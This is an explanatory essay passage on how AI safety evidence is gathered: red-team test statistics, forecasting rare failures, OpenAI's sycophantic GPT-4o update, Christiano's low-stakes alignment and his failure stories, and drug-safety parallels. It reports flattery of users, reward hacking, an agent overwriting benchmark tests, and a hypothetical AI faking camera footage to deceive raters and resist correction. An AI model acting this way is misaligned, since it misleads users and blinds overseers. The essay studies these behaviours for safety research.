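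The rule also assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real use. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) points out that safety benchmarks often contain many prompts built from the same template. If each template produces 25 prompts and results within a template have a correlation of 0.1, 520 prompts carry about as much information as 153 independent ones. If real users ask different kinds of questions, passing every test does not by itself put an upper limit on how often the model will fail on those questions.

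Kaur also compares the evidence from a clean record with that from one failure. Suppose a model has either a given failure rate or half that rate, and a tester tries 520 independent prompts. The table, calculated from Kaur's formulas, shows how much each result multiplies the odds that the model has the higher rate.

| Higher rate | No failures | One failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
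| 1 in 1,000 | 0.77 | 1.54 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.997 | 1.99 |

In the first row, even one failure is evidence for the lower rate, because a model with the higher rate would fail about five times on average. In the last row, a clean record is almost no evidence for either rate, but one failure doubles the odds of the higher rate. A single reproducible case is enough to show that a model can produce a dangerous output, however many ordinary prompts it has handled safely.

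The number of clean tests needed depends on how bad a mistake would be. Suppose that releasing the worse model would be 100 times as bad as delaying the better one, and that before testing, the model is equally likely to be either one. Kaur calculates that the tester needs 915 clean tests if the higher rate is 1 in 100, but 92,097 if it is 1 in 10,000.

### Estimating failures that are too rare to sample

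Testers can learn more from each prompt by estimating how likely it is to produce a bad response, instead of recording whether it did so once. Jones, Tong and colleagues did this for prompts about dangerous chemicals and biological substances in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025). They took the ten highest probabilities in a set of 100 to 1,000 prompts and extrapolated to sets of 10,000 to 90,000. Their forecast of the highest probability in the larger set was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time.

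Another method works towards rare events in stages. A tester keeps the worst tenth of the responses, tries variations on the prompts that produced them, and keeps the worst tenth again. After three rounds, the remaining responses represent the worst one in 1,000. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) used this approach in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* to estimate how often models give excessively long or repetitive responses, with as few as 200 tests. However, their prompts were artificial strings of tokens, and they caution that the results aren't estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

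To get closer to real use, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, had a new model write the next response in past ChatGPT conversations. They compared this method with tests built from difficult prompts, in the categories where a comparison was possible. When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, their method predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the tests. But for one form of reward hacking in GPT-5.4, the researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses and later found 35.2. They attribute their largest errors mainly to differences between the simulation and the real service, such as how tools behaved.

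### When user approval was the wrong thing to measure

More tests don't help if they measure the wrong thing. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so a harm to one in a million of them each week would have affected 500 people a week.

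OpenAI trains its models on a combination of reward signals. For this update it added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses. These ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer a response that agrees with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that this signal and several other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

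A modest change in weights can have this effect. Suppose the main signal gives an honest response 0.6 and a flattering one 0.5, while user ratings give them 0.5 and 0.8. If ratings make up 20% of the total reward, the honest response scores 0.58 and the flattering one 0.56. If they make up 30%, the scores are 0.57 and 0.59, so training favours the flattering response.

Before the release, OpenAI's offline tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. The user trial used measures such as thumbs-up ratings, preferences between two responses and how much people used the model. These were close to what the new reward signal encouraged, so the trial was poorly suited to showing that users could approve of a worse model. A larger trial would only have measured their approval more precisely. None of OpenAI's release tests specifically tracked flattery.

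Some of the company's expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, though they hadn't identified flattery as the problem and some were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the good results and released the update. By Sunday 27 April, the model was clearly behaving badly. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, thought the biggest mistake was trusting automated tests and user trials over the testers. OpenAI also called the decision wrong and said that in future it would block releases on the basis of such impressions, even when the measurements looked good.

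The good results were a weak reason to dismiss the testers' doubts, because no test had measured the behaviour that may have prompted them. But the episode doesn't prove that testers' impressions are generally reliable. It became well known because the release went badly, and OpenAI doesn't say how often its testers had similar doubts about updates that caused no trouble.

### When is average performance enough?

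Developers can accept occasional failures if there is time to correct them. In *Low stakes alignment*, Christiano (2021) calls a situation low-stakes if we care very little about any small number of decisions. Developers can then train the system on the cases that arise, without foreseeing every difficult one. The system may behave badly for a while when conditions change, but developers can retrain it before the losses add up to much.

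Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, also gives a formal version. Let ρ be the most that a single decision can change the outcome, k the delay before the developers can retrain on new data, measured in decisions, and T the total number of decisions. The aim is for the system's total loss, compared with a system that does what its developers intend, to be at most a constant times

ρ × k × √T

The average loss per decision is then at most a constant times ρk/√T, which shrinks as the system makes more decisions. If the constant is 1, ρ is 1 and k is 100, the limit is 0.1 per decision after a million decisions and 0.01 after a hundred million. If ρ is 20,000, as in the opening example, the limit after a hundred million decisions is still 200, which is too high to be reassuring when the system earns 1 per use. Mathematicians have proved bounds of this kind for a simpler class of learning problems,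 and Christiano gives informal reasons to expect something similar for neural networks.

In a high-stakes setting, a few bad decisions can do damage that later training can't repair and earlier good behaviour doesn't make up for. For example, an AI system that could quickly corrupt its own training or seize resources from people might prevent its developers from correcting it.

Low stakes don't guarantee safety either. Christiano describes a world where every big change takes thousands of small steps, so no single decision can do much harm. People could still lose control gradually if they didn't understand what the steps were leading to. Retraining corrects only the mistakes that the training objective penalizes.

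Whether the stakes are low can also depend on whose losses we count. OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update within days, but it couldn't undo anything a user had already done on the model's encouragement.

### Rejecting a proposal because of one plausible story

Christiano applies a stricter standard when he assesses training methods on paper. He rejects or revises a method if he can find a plausible story in which it produces an AI that strategically deceives people and resists correction.

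One method Christiano considers trains an AI to predict what cameras will record if it takes various actions. People rate the predicted videos, and the AI looks for plans whose videos they would rate highly. In his story, the AI understands the world better than the people do. It finds a plan that gains influence in ways they can't see and uses it to tamper with the cameras. The faked recordings look better than any real outcome, so this plan gets the highest rating.

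Christiano thinks something like this is fairly likely to happen eventually, but far from certain. He rejects the method anyway because he wants one that would work whatever neural networks learn. One plausible way for it to fail is enough to show that it doesn't meet this standard. The story doesn't show how likely the method is to fail in practice. But inventing a story takes much less time than running an experiment, and the story can involve AI systems nobody can build yet.

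Critics worry that such a strict standard would reject everything. One reader noted that developers can never fully control what a neural network learns, which could be an objection to any method. Christiano replied that he wants a story that describes how something bad happens, and this objection doesn't. He then adds details to such a story to check whether it holds together. In one of his stories, an AI predicted events by simulating the world atom by atom. This was impossible because the simulation would have had to include the computer running it. But a version with a less detailed simulation showed the same basic problem with the method, so he still counted it against the method.

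He put the chance of finding a method that survives this process at 25–50%. If every method failed, he hoped to find a common obstacle in the stories. The standard is therefore useful for choosing what to research, but it isn't enough to decide whether to release a particular system. People can usually tell a plausible bad story about releasing it and another about holding it back, so they have to compare how likely and how harmful the outcomes are.

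Another objection is that the imagined failure may never happen. The weak Python tests described earlier had only a small average effect on new tasks, so a critic who relied on a plausible story about them would have overestimated the damage. But a researcher could safely train those models and measure the result. If the feared outcome is irreversible, waiting to see how often it happens defeats the purpose of the warning.

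### How often are early warnings right?

Medicine offers some evidence from published reports of individual patients who may have been harmed by a drug. Loke, Mattishent and Navaneetharaja (2024), in *New Adverse Drug Reaction Signals from 2017 to 2021*, describe an earlier study that followed up 63 such reports. Almost six years after publication, 52 of the suspected side effects had received no detailed evaluation, and controlled studies had supported only three. Loke and colleagues also looked at 56 warnings that researchers had found by searching databases of reported side effects. They found no study that confirmed any of these warnings, and one that found no link. Most of the warnings remain untested, so we can't tell from these figures how many were false.

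Individual reports have nevertheless led to many drug withdrawals. *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2016) found that case reports were the best available evidence for 71% of the withdrawals. The share fell from 85% for drugs launched in the 1950s to 35% for those launched between 2000 and 2008. The median time between the first report of harm and the first withdrawal was six years. The review covered only withdrawn drugs, so it can't show how many similar reports about other drugs were false alarms.

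*Delays in the post-marketing withdrawal of drugs*, an earlier review by the same team, looked at 95 drugs withdrawn after deaths and found that only eight of the withdrawals were based on randomised comparisons. It suggests that regulators often followed the precautionary principle, under which a serious threat can justify action before anyone has fully established the cause.

### Acting before the frequency is known

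A warning can be worth acting on even if it is probably wrong. Let h be the probability that it is right, L the harm from ignoring a correct warning, and C the harm from a delay that would prevent L. Delaying is better on average when h × L is greater than C. If one warning in ten is right, delaying is better when L is more than ten times C.

The value of h depends on how selectively people give warnings. If testers have doubts about 60% of bad updates and 20% of good ones, their doubts triple the odds that an update is bad. If they have doubts about 60% of both, their doubts don't change the odds. Kaur similarly points out that an attack on a model's safeguards can't help distinguish safe models from unsafe ones if it succeeds equally often against both. A company could estimate these rates by recording its testers' doubts about every update, including those that turn out well.

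Some single cases also contain strong evidence of their cause. In *Anecdotes that provide definitive evidence*, Aronson and Hauben (2006) give the examples of a kidney stone made mostly of the drug the patient was taking and an infection with the same organism that had contaminated a medicine. They argue that doctors need no further study to conclude that the treatment caused the harm in such cases, but do need one to find out how common the harm is.

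A record of an agent overwriting SWE-Lancer's tests would be similar evidence about a benchmark. It would show how the agent got its score, and anyone with access to the benchmark could repeat the exploit. A tester's feeling that a model is slightly off is much weaker evidence, but it can suggest what to test next. For example, OpenAI could have compared how the old and new versions of GPT-4o responded to users who were plainly wrong.

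Less disruptive actions need weaker evidence to justify them. Drug regulators can add a warning to a label or advise certain patients against a drug without withdrawing it. OpenAI changed GPT-4o's instructions in one night, while restoring the old model took about another day. When a quick, reversible step is available, a developer can take it after one credible report of serious harm and then measure how often the problem occurs.
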